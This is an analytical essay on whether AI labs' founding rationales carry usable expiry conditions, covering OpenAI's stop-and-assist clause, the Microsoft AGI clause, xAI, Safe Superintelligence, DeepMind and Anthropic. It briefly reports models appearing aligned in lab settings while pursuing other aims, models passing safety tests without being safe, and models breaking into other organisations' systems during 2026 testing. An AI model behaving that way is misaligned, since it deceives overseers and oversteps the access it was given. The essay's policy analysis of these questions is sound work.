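Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model gives a rough way to do the counting that the founders left out. Suppose that a safe win by Google would be harmful and a safe win by anyone else would not. Let g be the harm of a safe Google win as a share of the harm of a catastrophe, so that g = 1 means the two are equally bad. If there are n evenly matched labs, including Google, and the chance of disaster is D, then:

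expected harm = D + g × (1 − D) / n

The second term is there because Google wins one race in n, and its win matters only if the world survives it. A newcomer makes a Google win less likely but raises D. In the harshest version of the model, D is 2/3 with two labs, and the expected harm is 2/3 + g/6. With three labs, D is 3/4 and the expected harm is 3/4 + g/12. The two harms are equal when g is 1, so a third lab lowers expected harm only if a safe Google win would be worse than a catastrophe.

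The table gives the break-even value for each newcomer in the full-information version of the model, with an enmity of 1. As before, a higher μ gives skill more weight.

| Newcomer | Break-even g if μ = 1 | Break-even g if μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Second lab | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Third lab | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Fourth lab | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| Fifth lab | 2.00 | 1.45 |

Someone who thought in 2015 that a Google monopoly would be half as bad as a catastrophe could have justified founding a second lab if μ was 4, but not a third. By the fifth lab, the argument requires a safe Google win to be worse than a catastrophe in both versions. The model leaves out safety research and influence over policy, and it assumes that the newcomer is no more careful than anyone else, so it can't settle the question for a real lab. It does suggest that the counterweight argument weakens with each entrant even if nobody's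 opinion of Google changes. By the end of 2023, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were all training large models alongside Google and OpenAI. OpenAI could have argued that it was more careful than the others, but this would have been hard to defend in the case of Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI largely over safety.

### The reasons that replaced it

OpenAI next argued that it needed more capital. It wrote in 2024 that Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million, but realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. The non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the non-profit, that limited investors' returns. According to OpenAI (2024), Altman later wrote to Musk that he had seen no alternative given the capital required, and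 that the board could cancel all the equity if necessary for safety.

The need for capital explained how OpenAI would build AGI. Whether it should still do so depended on the older premise about rivals, and the need for capital was no evidence that this premise still held. The power to cancel equity was a strong consequence, but no condition was set for using it. The founders also had a cost estimate that could have prompted a review. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk there was reason to believe AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had arranged computing deals worth up to about $1.5 trillion, roughly 150 times as much. Much of that capacity serves paying customers, so the figures aren't quite comparable, but the estimate was clearly no longer a guide to what the project would cost.

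Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have settled whether the company had abandoned its original purpose, but the jury never decided that question. In May 2026 it took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

Altman had written in 2015 that nobody could stop AI. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made the broader case that stopping it forever was neither possible nor desirable, because the potential benefits were so great. Adding "desirable" changed the argument, because if the reason to build AGI is that it will do enormous good, that reason does not expire however many careful rivals there are.

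The same post defended OpenAI's plan to deploy early, releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems so that people and governments could adapt while the stakes were fairly low. It also said that OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and harms shifted. Its examples of harms were empowering malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and "accelerating an unsafe race".

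Of the seven parts of a usable condition, this has a premise, some possible indicators and a vague consequence. It lacks a trigger, a judge, a review date and an amendment rule, and it applies to releasing models but not to building them. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the post to an imagined ExxonMobil promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI also called for independent audits and public standards on when to stop a training run. But it is right about the main weakness, that the company decides when the threat has become real.

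### The argument from unused computing power

The 2023 post also reported that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and for the takeoff, the climb from the first AGI to much more powerful systems, to be slow. One reason was compute overhang, the computing power that advanced AI could use but does not yet. If chips keep getting cheaper while AI research is delayed, plenty of hardware may already be available to run AGI when the breakthrough happens.

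If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, it falls by a factor of 256 in 20 years, so hardware that costs $7 trillion today would cost about $27 billion, which one large company could afford. People worried that someone who found the right algorithm then could scale it up almost at once, without the years of building that would give others a chance to notice problems. Starting early, while chips are scarce, should avoid such a jump.

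The argument for moving quickly assumes that a chip shortage is what slows the takeoff, and that the lab making the argument does little to relieve the shortage. It fails if that lab pays for a large expansion of the chip supply. In early 2024 the press reported that Altman wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion for chip production. Critics pointed out that he had justified moving quickly as a way to avoid a stockpile of chips and was now trying to increase the supply. OpenAI's 2025 computing deals strengthened their case.

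Altman's defenders replied that chips which go straight into use are not a stockpile, because developers learn from each larger system as they build it. They added that AI chips suit today's networks and might not run a very different design, and that much of the investment would have happened anyway. The first reply is the most convincing, but chips that now serve customers still count towards the overhang if their owner could switch them to a new system. The second depends on AGI being unlike current models, which OpenAI has given little reason to expect. The third is odd coming from a company that places some of the largest orders in the industry.

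OpenAI did not name a level of chip supply at which it would drop the overhang argument for speed. One possible indicator is the world's total AI computing capacity divided by the amount the largest training run uses. At a ratio of 100, a lab with enough money could scale up training a hundredfold using existing chips. If the ratio kept rising while labs still cited overhang as a reason for speed, the argument's premise would be in doubt.

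OpenAI suggested in the same post that leading developers might one day agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. If chip factories kept running at full speed under such a limit, the stock of unused chips would grow until the limit ended, so anyone concerned about overhang should want the agreement to cover chips too.

### Many companies instead of one

In November 2026 Altman and Brockman returned to the question of how many companies should build AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which they wrote, argued that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. It also proposed limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mint quotes them as preferring "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed" to a race with one winner.

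The aim is close to the 2015 one, but it makes OpenAI's own place less important. If OpenAI were one of six successful companies and left, the other five would still prevent a monopoly. Like Brockman's 2016 answer, the aim does not specify a number for "many".

A month earlier Altman had apparently sounded less relaxed about the competition when speaking to his staff. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in The Information, describes an internal meeting at which he discussed ways to govern superintelligence. He preferred an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also raised a merger of the main labs, which he called the "Demis plan", and opposed letting one company get far enough ahead to stop the others. Yet he told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited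 for everyone to agree. The original article relied on two unnamed people.

If the danger is a single winner, OpenAI could fall behind Anthropic and Google without causing it, so Altman needs another premise to explain why OpenAI must stay near the front. He might believe that OpenAI is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, or that regulators listen only to leading labs. Either belief could be tested, and OpenAI could base an expiry condition on either if it were willing to write one down.

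### xAI

Musk decided that OpenAI had failed as a counterweight to Google and founded xAI as another. He complained about what OpenAI had become (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI was by then a strong lab, but Musk didn't count it because he regarded it as a closed, profit-seeking company under Microsoft's influence. If founders decide which rivals count, they can always conclude that there are too few and use that to justify a new lab.

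Musk drew criticism for setting up xAI in March 2023 and then, later that month, signing an open letter that asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter was organised by the Future of Life Institute. The two acts could be consistent, because a person can want everyone to stop and still want to compete if they won't. xAI's first chatbot, Grok, which came out that November, was also weaker than GPT-4, the letter's threshold. In July Musk said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well.

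Musk's explanation suggests that xAI should stop, or at least reconsider, once a pause becomes realistic. He did not say which governments or labs would have to agree for a pause to count as realistic, and xAI has no known written expiry condition. He also argued that an AI built to be curious and seek the truth would be safe because it would find humanity interesting, but he named no experimental result that would make him abandon this technical bet. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, so any decision to stop would now fall to a company that also has to fund rockets and satellites.

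### Safe Superintelligence

When Sutskever and his co-founders launched Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, they said it had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that selling nothing before then would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. Several frontier labs already existed, including at least one that put safety at the centre of its public identity, so the founders could not justify a new lab by pointing to a shortage of rivals. They justified it on the grounds that every other lab had to ship products. That justification would weaken if another well-funded lab could work without commercial pressure, or if Safe Superintelligence began selling products itself.

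The founders also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Read strictly, this plan would require the lab to wait whenever its safety work fell behind its capabilities. But they did not explain how they would measure whether safety was ahead.

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, both because the work might take a long time and because he saw value in the public seeing powerful AI in use. He expected a gradual release even under the original plan. This is close to OpenAI's 2023 case for early deployment, although Sutskever's lab had set itself apart by not deploying. He may well be right about gradual release, but long timelines and the value of public exposure were both foreseeable in 2024. The company has no known written expiry condition. If the founders had said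 in 2024 how many years without a product would be too many, it would be easier to judge whether the plan had reached its limit or he had changed his mind.

### DeepMind

DeepMind came first, so it had no established rival to counterbalance. Tom's Hardware suggests that its success was probably a major reason for OpenAI's creation. DeepMind's founders obtained safety terms when they sold the company to Google in 2014. Google reportedly agreed to create an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. These terms limited how Google could use the technology but did not address when DeepMind should stop building it. Google never published the board's membership, and DeepMind's attempt to gain more legal independence failed in 2021.

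Demis Hassabis has described something like a trigger for slowing down. On DeepMind's podcast in 2022, he said that as systems neared a "gray zone", the best course might be to stop pushing their performance and analyse them in minute detail, perhaps even proving things about them mathematically. He did not say where the zone begins or who would decide that DeepMind had reached it. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. Unlike the 2022 proposal, which DeepMind could have carried out alone based on what it found in its own models, this pause would require everyone else to agree first.

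## OpenAI's promise to stop competing, and its AGI clause with Microsoft

In its Charter, a short statement of principles released in April 2018, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Campaigners call this the stop-and-assist commitment. Unlike the pause Hassabis described, it did not depend on every other developer joining in.

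No other lab founded as a counterweight came closer to publishing an expiry condition than OpenAI did with its promise to stop competing. OpenAI wanted a careful developer at the front, and the promise described what it would do if someone else filled that role. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign over OpenAI's corporate structure, cited his remark to argue that the company must keep to its non-profit purpose.

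The Charter also gave OpenAI a reason to resist keeping its promise to stop competing. A few lines after the promise, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Keeping the promise would mean giving up that position.

### What each term leaves open

The promise depends on OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition leaves unclear whether "most" is measured by jobs, tasks or wages, and whether physical work counts. A lab could be two years from automating most office work and ten from automating most of the economy, so honest judges could disagree about whether it was close to AGI.

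OpenAI never defined "value-aligned". The term probably meant sharing the aims in the rest of the Charter, such as using AGI for everyone's benefit and not concentrating power unduly. Almost any lab would claim to share those aims. OpenAI could reject almost any lab by pointing to the lab's investors, military customers or parent company, although several of those objections now apply to OpenAI too. A fairer test would accept any rival that did at least as well as OpenAI on a published list of criteria, which might include outside testing before release and a legal duty to ignore profit in safety decisions.

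"Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, and a lab can worry sincerely about safety while cutting its testing short to catch up. "Project" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a research team or the company that owns it. In 2018, DeepMind's researchers might have qualified while its owner, Google, which OpenAI's founders had feared in 2015, did not.

"Before we do" could mean that a rival is close to AGI when OpenAI is not, or that the rival is likely to finish first. Suppose three labs, including OpenAI, are equally good, and each independently has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Both rivals then have a better-than-even chance of success. But each lab's chance of finishing first is only about 31%, so neither rival would qualify if success meant winning. A trigger based on winning would rarely apply to a close race between several labs, which is what OpenAI said it was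 worried about.

OpenAI offered an example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Its strength is that it is a forecast, so nobody has to wait for near-certainty, as Groves did with the German bomb. But somebody has to estimate the probability, and OpenAI can see only what its rivals publish. The rival knows most about its own progress, but it might exaggerate that progress to win OpenAI's help or hide it to keep competitors calm. OpenAI also wrote that this "might be" a "typical" trigger, so even an agreed figure of 51% would not clearly oblige it to do anything.

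Two years would give OpenAI little time to negotiate and provide its help, the details of which it left to "case-by-case agreements". If the monthly chance of AGI arriving stays constant until it arrives, a 50% chance over two years means a 16% chance in the first six months and a 29% chance in the first year, so negotiations that took a year would finish too late almost three times in ten. The talks could easily take that long, because the two sides would have to agree which staff and computers would move, who would own the finished system and what would happen to OpenAI's customers. The rival could refuse, and competition authorities might object. OpenAI could have shortened this process by publishing a draft agreement in 2018, when it had no products and few people would have been upset.

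### Why OpenAI promised to assist as well as to stop

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model helps explain why the promise has two parts. In the full-information version with an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the next team. If a careful leader has a capability of 2.0, OpenAI 1.8 and a third lab 1.75, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

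| What OpenAI does | Third lab's capability | Leader's gap | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps competing | 1.75 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Stops | 1.75 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Stops, and its help adds 0.3 to the leader's capability | 1.75 | 0.55 | 45% |
| Stops | 1.40 | 0.60 | 40% |

When the third lab is close behind, nearly all the benefit comes from the help. When it is far behind, stopping alone halves the risk. The numbers are invented, but the value of OpenAI's promise depends on labs that the Charter does not mention.

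When Altman explained in 2025 why OpenAI would abandon its cap on investors' profits, he argued that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. The same reasoning weakens stop-and-assist. It also suggests a better version, in which several labs make the same promise and those that fall behind all help the most careful leader.

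### Two occasions when the clause might have applied

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Within days, according to press reports, directors approached Anthropic about merging the two companies under Dario Amodei, who declined. Helen Toner, one of the directors, had reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Her reported view is close to the Charter's idea that AGI could go well without OpenAI building it.

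There is no public evidence, however, that the directors relied on the stop-and-assist clause, and the facts did not fit it well. Anthropic was a plausible "safety-conscious project", but it had no clear lead over OpenAI, and nobody had shown that it was probably within two years of AGI. The board also needed a new chief executive, which is enough to explain its approach to Anthropic. The episode did show that the promise could be hard to keep. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned, and he was back within days. A board that ordered the company to assist a rival could face the same revolt, and the staff who left might resume competing elsewhere.

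In March 2026 critics argued more directly that the clause already applied. They cited Altman's public statements about when AGI would arrive as evidence that the two-year window had opened, and public rankings of AI models as evidence that rivals had overtaken OpenAI. If one of those rivals was value-aligned and safety-conscious, they argued, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with it.

The rankings are the weak part because they order released models by users' votes or test scores, which can show which model is best but not how close it is to AGI. They also leave out models that labs have not released. The order can change with every launch, and a company that had handed its staff and chips to a rival could not take them back whenever a new model reversed the ranking.

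Altman's timelines are better evidence, but they are mostly about OpenAI, while the clause depends on whether another project is close to AGI. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), by September 2026 he was predicting that something he counted as AGI would be running inside OpenAI before 2027. If he was right, OpenAI may have been the closest project, in which case the clause did not apply. Chief executives also have commercial reasons to predict quick success.

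The argument also had to assume that a rival met the two undefined conditions. Anthropic was the obvious candidate. Not For Private Gain later noted that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all broken into other organisations' systems during testing in 2026, and judged the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face arguably the most serious. A critic could say that Anthropic did better than OpenAI, while OpenAI could say that nobody had done well enough to deserve its help.

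The March argument showed that OpenAI needed to explain whether its promise applied yet, though not that it had to stop competing. The promise covered the last two years before AGI, and OpenAI's chief executive expected AGI very soon, so the company couldn't put the question off. If the Charter had included a review date, OpenAI would have had to say which rivals it considered careful, how close it thought they were to AGI, and why it was still competing.

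### Whether the clause is still in force

In April 2026 OpenAI published "Our principles", a new statement that omits the stop-and-assist promise. Some reports that month said that OpenAI had dropped the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* reported that the line had been "removed entirely from the 2026 version", and counted twelve mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the new statement.

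But OpenAI did not delete the clause. The mistake was to treat the new principles as a revised Charter, when OpenAI had published them as a separate document and left the Charter on its website. The Charter page still carried the whole clause, including its example trigger, on 24 June 2026, and Not For Private Gain reported in September that the clause was still there.

The reports were right that OpenAI's priorities had changed. In June OpenAI (2026) said that five core principles guided its work, beginning with "democratization". Altman had written on his blog in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". That is hard to reconcile with the Charter's promise, which would add OpenAI's strength to whichever careful project was about to build AGI first. OpenAI could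 reasonably argue that it now fears a single winner more than a race. It has not publicly used that argument to withdraw the promise, and its November 2026 statement on superintelligence did not mention the Charter.

The promise once had a firmer place in OpenAI's legal structure. In 2023 OpenAI cited it, alongside the profit cap, as a part of that structure that kept its incentives aligned with a good outcome. It described the clause as assisting other organisations "to advance safety" instead of racing with them, which is milder than "stop competing". According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, the for-profit company's operating agreement went further, providing that the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

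In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would have become a minority shareholder without control. By default, that plan would not have preserved the stop-and-assist promise, according to a comparison by Not For Private Gain. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, insisted on changes before they let a restructuring go ahead in October 2025. The restructuring removed the profit cap but kept the Charter.

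It is less clear how much of the Charter's force they saved. The summary accompanying 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes the Charter, including stop-and-assist, as still binding. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is less definite. It requires the new public benefit corporation to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A court might hold that OpenAI promised to follow those principles, especially since the Attorney General expressly relied on the company's statements when he agreed not to object. It might also hold that OpenAI only had to keep the Charter on its website.

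The agreement is also weak on amendments. OpenAI's non-profit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, including a change to the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation. The OpenAI Charter is a separate document, and changes to it are not on the list. The agreement refers to the Charter as it appears on OpenAI's website and does not quote it, so a later edit might start a dispute over which wording counts. Taking the page down would probably be a breach, and the state could go to court in San Francisco over it. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

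The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee, which the restructuring kept, is a possible judge of whether the stop-and-assist promise applies. It can require safety measures up to and including halting a model's release. In safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI put the promise under the heading "Long-term safety", so the committee could argue that its job includes deciding whether a rival is close and careful, and that the cost to investors is irrelevant. But OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", and the power to halt a release does not obviously include the power to make the company help a competitor. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff.

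Enforcing the promise would also wipe out much of the value of the non-profit's stake in OpenAI, which was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and of its warrant for more shares if the company's valuation increases tenfold within 15 years. The non-profit's directors have a legal duty to the mission, so they could not properly refuse just to protect that value. But they could find many respectable reasons to doubt that a rival was close to AGI.

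The clause is therefore still OpenAI's published policy, as far as the public record to September 2026 shows, but OpenAI has not visibly prepared to use it. Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm the promise in its first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October 2026, and to describe its preparations.

### The clause in the Microsoft deal

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also attached a consequence to reaching AGI. Willison (2026) followed this clause through the companies' announcements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. This was meant to let the non-profit govern AGI for everyone's benefit, free of its largest investor.

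The AGI clause determined who could profit from what OpenAI built. It was not an expiry condition for OpenAI's founding justification, since it would not have stopped OpenAI from building anything. But like the Charter's promise, it depended on an event in AI development, and because money was at stake, the two companies had to define that event more precisely.

| Version | Test for AGI | Who decided | What AGI would end |
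|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Charter's general definition was the public one | OpenAI's non-profit board, by OpenAI's later account | Microsoft's rights to new technology |
| 2023 agreement | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits | No outside judge known | Microsoft's rights to new technology |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition that the companies did not publish | OpenAI declared AGI and an independent expert panel verified it | Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to research methods |
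| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

The public learned of the 2023 test only in December 2024, when The Information described documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. Under the test, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion.

A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure how much of that work a system can do. A popular assistant that needed constant supervision might earn $100 billion over enough years, while a much more capable system might earn less if competition drove prices down. The test makes more sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft everything it was owed. The test also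 depended on systems' "ability" to earn the money, so the companies could still have argued about a forecast.

The October 2025 terms dealt with that problem by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models, would last until the panel agreed or through 2030, whichever came first. This was a much better design than the Charter's because it had an outside decision-maker and a fixed date when the right would end even if nobody could agree about AGI.

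The panel's job, however, was to check a claim of AGI, and only OpenAI could make one. That made sense as protection for Microsoft, which stood to lose if OpenAI declared AGI too early. It would have been little use to anyone worried that OpenAI might have AGI and not say so.

The same deal also took away the clause's main purpose, so the panel's decision mattered less. Microsoft could now commercialise OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even after AGI. Whitmer called this a "poignant loss" for the public, because AGI would no longer belong exclusively to the non-profit.

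On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they announced new terms. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Verge agreed that the clause had ended. This seems right, because the remaining rights and payments now have fixed end dates and no longer depend on whether anyone has built AGI.

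### What a counterparty added

Microsoft would lose valuable rights if OpenAI declared AGI too early, and OpenAI might never escape the arrangement if the definition was too strict. These opposing interests led to a test, a judge and a final date within about six years. OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing had none of these after eight years. Nobody stood to lose a contractual right if OpenAI left the promise vague, and the rival that might benefit from it was not a party to any agreement.

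But each company was protecting its own interests, and the two could agree to drop the AGI clause. OpenAI was trying to complete its restructuring in 2025 and wanted Microsoft's cooperation, while Microsoft wanted rights that would not end on a disputed date, so fixed dates suited both. The people who were supposed to benefit from keeping AGI from Microsoft had no vote. The attorneys general did not stop the change, and the notice rule in California's agreement does not cover the terms of OpenAI's licence to Microsoft.

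The two promises could also have conflicted. Before April 2026, Microsoft's exclusive rights to some of OpenAI's technology were due to last until AGI. A rival coming close to AGI would not have ended those rights, so OpenAI might have needed Microsoft's permission to give that rival its models. The full contracts are not public, so it is hard to say how serious this obstacle was. The switch to a non-exclusive licence should have made it easier to assist a rival, though nothing suggests that this was the reason for the switch.

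The precise AGI clause with Microsoft is gone, while the vague promise to stop competing is still on OpenAI's website. OpenAI had a strong reason to negotiate its way out of a clause that might cost it billions, but the promise has never cost it anything, so it can stay there for years. California's agreement lets the Attorney General go to court over the Charter's promise, as Microsoft could over its own rights, but it does not define a trigger to enforce.

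The end of the Microsoft clause also changes what would happen if Altman's prediction for the end of 2026 came true. Under the October 2025 terms, the expert panel would have reviewed any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights if the panel agreed. Under the terms announced in April, Altman can call a system AGI with no published effect on what Microsoft owns or what OpenAI owes it.

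## Anthropic's early restraint about advancing the frontier, 2021 to 2024

Anthropic's early restraint concerned how far ahead of other labs it should get. Anthropic made no promise like the one in OpenAI's Charter, which covered what OpenAI would do if a careful rival got close to AGI. In spring 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of Claude but used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by the following March Anthropic had begun deploying Claude.

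Anthropic explained the decision in its 2023 essay on AI safety. It generally did not publish its research on making AI more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and it wanted to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do. Anthropic wrote that it had started to deploy Claude now that "the gap between it and the public state of the art is ...".

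### A condition with no number

The decision implies a condition on the size of Anthropic's lead, since its premise is that releasing a model well ahead of everyone else's would speed up the race. The indicator is the gap between Claude and the best publicly available model. But Anthropic did not say how small the gap had to be, or whether it measured the gap in months, computing power or test scores. It was also describing a choice it had already made, and did not promise to repeat it. Outsiders could not have checked the condition, because only Anthropic could compare an unreleased Claude with its rivals.

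The condition also applied only to releases, so Anthropic could have trained a model a year ahead of the public state of the art and kept it in the laboratory without contradicting that passage.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from early 2022, that the company should not race ahead, build models "way bigger" than other organisations were building, or "ramp up excitement or hype" about the latest advances. But he said it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". He gave no figure for either the upper or the lower limit. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, added that a company that wanted to avoid feeding a race had no clear guidelines, so every lab was working it out alone.

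Staying close behind the leader also affects safety, since in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model a close second team pushes the leader to take fewer precautions. Keeping a strong model secret helps more, because a rival can't respond to a lead it doesn't know about. This is a good argument for Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022.

*My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, which someone considering a job at Anthropic wrote after talking to its staff, suggests that the company already accepted some acceleration. The post, published shortly before the 2023 essay, describes Anthropic as aiming to be one of the "top players", competitive with OpenAI and DeepMind. It says the strategy makes sense only if Anthropic brings forward a solution to AI safety by more than it brings forward AGI.

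Suppose that without Anthropic, AGI would arrive in 2035 and a reliable way to make it safe in 2037. If Anthropic's work moves these dates to 2034 and 2035, the strategy passes the test, because the safety method arrives two years sooner and AGI only one. But AGI still arrives a year before anyone can reliably make it safe. This is the right comparison for judging whether Anthropic helps, though nobody can observe either date in the world without Anthropic.

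The post also listed, as a premise, that Anthropic would change course if a better idea appeared or if "mission drift" became very obvious to the Amodeis, which makes the founders the judges of their own strategy. The writer had the impression that Anthropic would change direction if its staff made credible arguments for it, but noted that this was untested and that people who join Anthropic tend to agree with its strategy already. A commenter asked what evidence would move Anthropic away from its approach, and whether it would assist another careful project close to AGI, as OpenAI had promised to.

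### Three scenarios

Anthropic's 2023 essay partly answered the question about evidence. It described a range of possible worlds that differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and set out what Anthropic would do in each.

| Scenario | What is true | Anthropic's role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing safety methods are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with structural risks |
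| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, and find and spread safe training methods |
| Near-pessimistic | Anthropic did not define this case | Possibly join a collective effort on safety research while AI progress halts |
| Pessimistic | Safety is essentially unsolvable | Gather evidence and "sound the alarm" so that institutions can prevent dangerous AI |

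The pessimistic scenario is the closest the essay comes to an expiry condition, but it is unclear whether Anthropic itself would have to stop anything. The "we" who must not build very advanced AI could mean humanity, and Anthropic gave itself the role of persuading others. Since it also believed that convincing evidence of danger would have to come from large models, it could keep training frontier models in the pessimistic scenario to gather that evidence.

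The harder problem is telling which scenario is real. Failed safety techniques would point to the pessimistic one, but Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic worlds "might look like optimistic scenarios" until very powerful systems exist. A model could pass every safety test without being safe. Anthropic thought that distinguishing such a model from a safe one would be "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability", the study of a model's internal workings. Its best evidence therefore depended on interpretability, which might not be ready in time.

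Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a July 2025 podcast that the company had no evidence of being in the pessimistic world and that its techniques seemed to be working. He also saw evidence against the optimistic world, because models in laboratory settings had appeared aligned while pursuing some other aim. He concluded that the middle world was the most likely.

His inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on the warning in the essay. Suppose Anthropic had started with a 20% credence in the pessimistic scenario, and that its methods would look successful today in 90% of the better worlds and 60% of the pessimistic ones. Apparent success would then lower that credence to about 14%. If the methods would look successful in 90% of the pessimistic worlds too, the credence would stay at 20%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic would need estimates like them to judge how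 much its good results should reassure anyone.

Anthropic also wrote that it should "always act under the assumption" that it might be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario, unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. This puts the burden of proof on optimists, as a cautious company should. But Anthropic did not say what acting on the assumption would involve. It could mean testing carefully or stopping frontier training.

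### Whether intermediate should count as near-pessimistic

One critic of the essay argues that nearly all intermediate scenarios should count as near-pessimistic. Anthropic wrote that in an intermediate scenario enough focused work "can" prevent a catastrophe. The critic replies that the work might still fail, so what a lab should do depends on the probability of failure. In the critic's view, if a lab or an outside evaluator thought the next model had even a 1% chance of causing human extinction, the lab should halt and work on safety. The critic would have global regulation cap this risk at one in a million.

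The size of the limit matters because labs build many models. Ten successive models that each carried a 1% risk would carry a combined risk of nearly 10%, compared with about 0.001% if each carried a one-in-a-million risk. Mann put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI at between 0 and 10%. His estimate covered AI as a whole, not one model, but a figure near the top of that range would still be hard to reconcile with the critic's limit.

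No evaluator can currently show that a new kind of system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, so in practice the limit would prohibit any model powerful enough for extinction to be a concern. Some people would welcome that. A lab that believes in the replacement argument would reply that if it stopped alone, a less careful developer would lead instead, and the critic's answer relies on regulation that does not yet exist. The criticism still identifies a real gap, because Anthropic gave different instructions for intermediate and near-pessimistic worlds without saying where one ends and the other begins, and the company was always likely to be near that boundary.

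Amodei came closer to setting a threshold in July 2025, when he said he would advocate slowing down a lot if models got a few years ahead while the methods for controlling them stayed as they were. The idea is usable because it compares progress in capabilities with progress in safety. But he offered no measure of safety progress, and he was talking about what he would advocate, not what Anthropic would do.

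### What people say they were told

Before 2024, many people who followed Anthropic believed it had a further rule against pushing the frontier. Anthropic never published such a rule, and the evidence for it is mainly private conversations that people remember differently.

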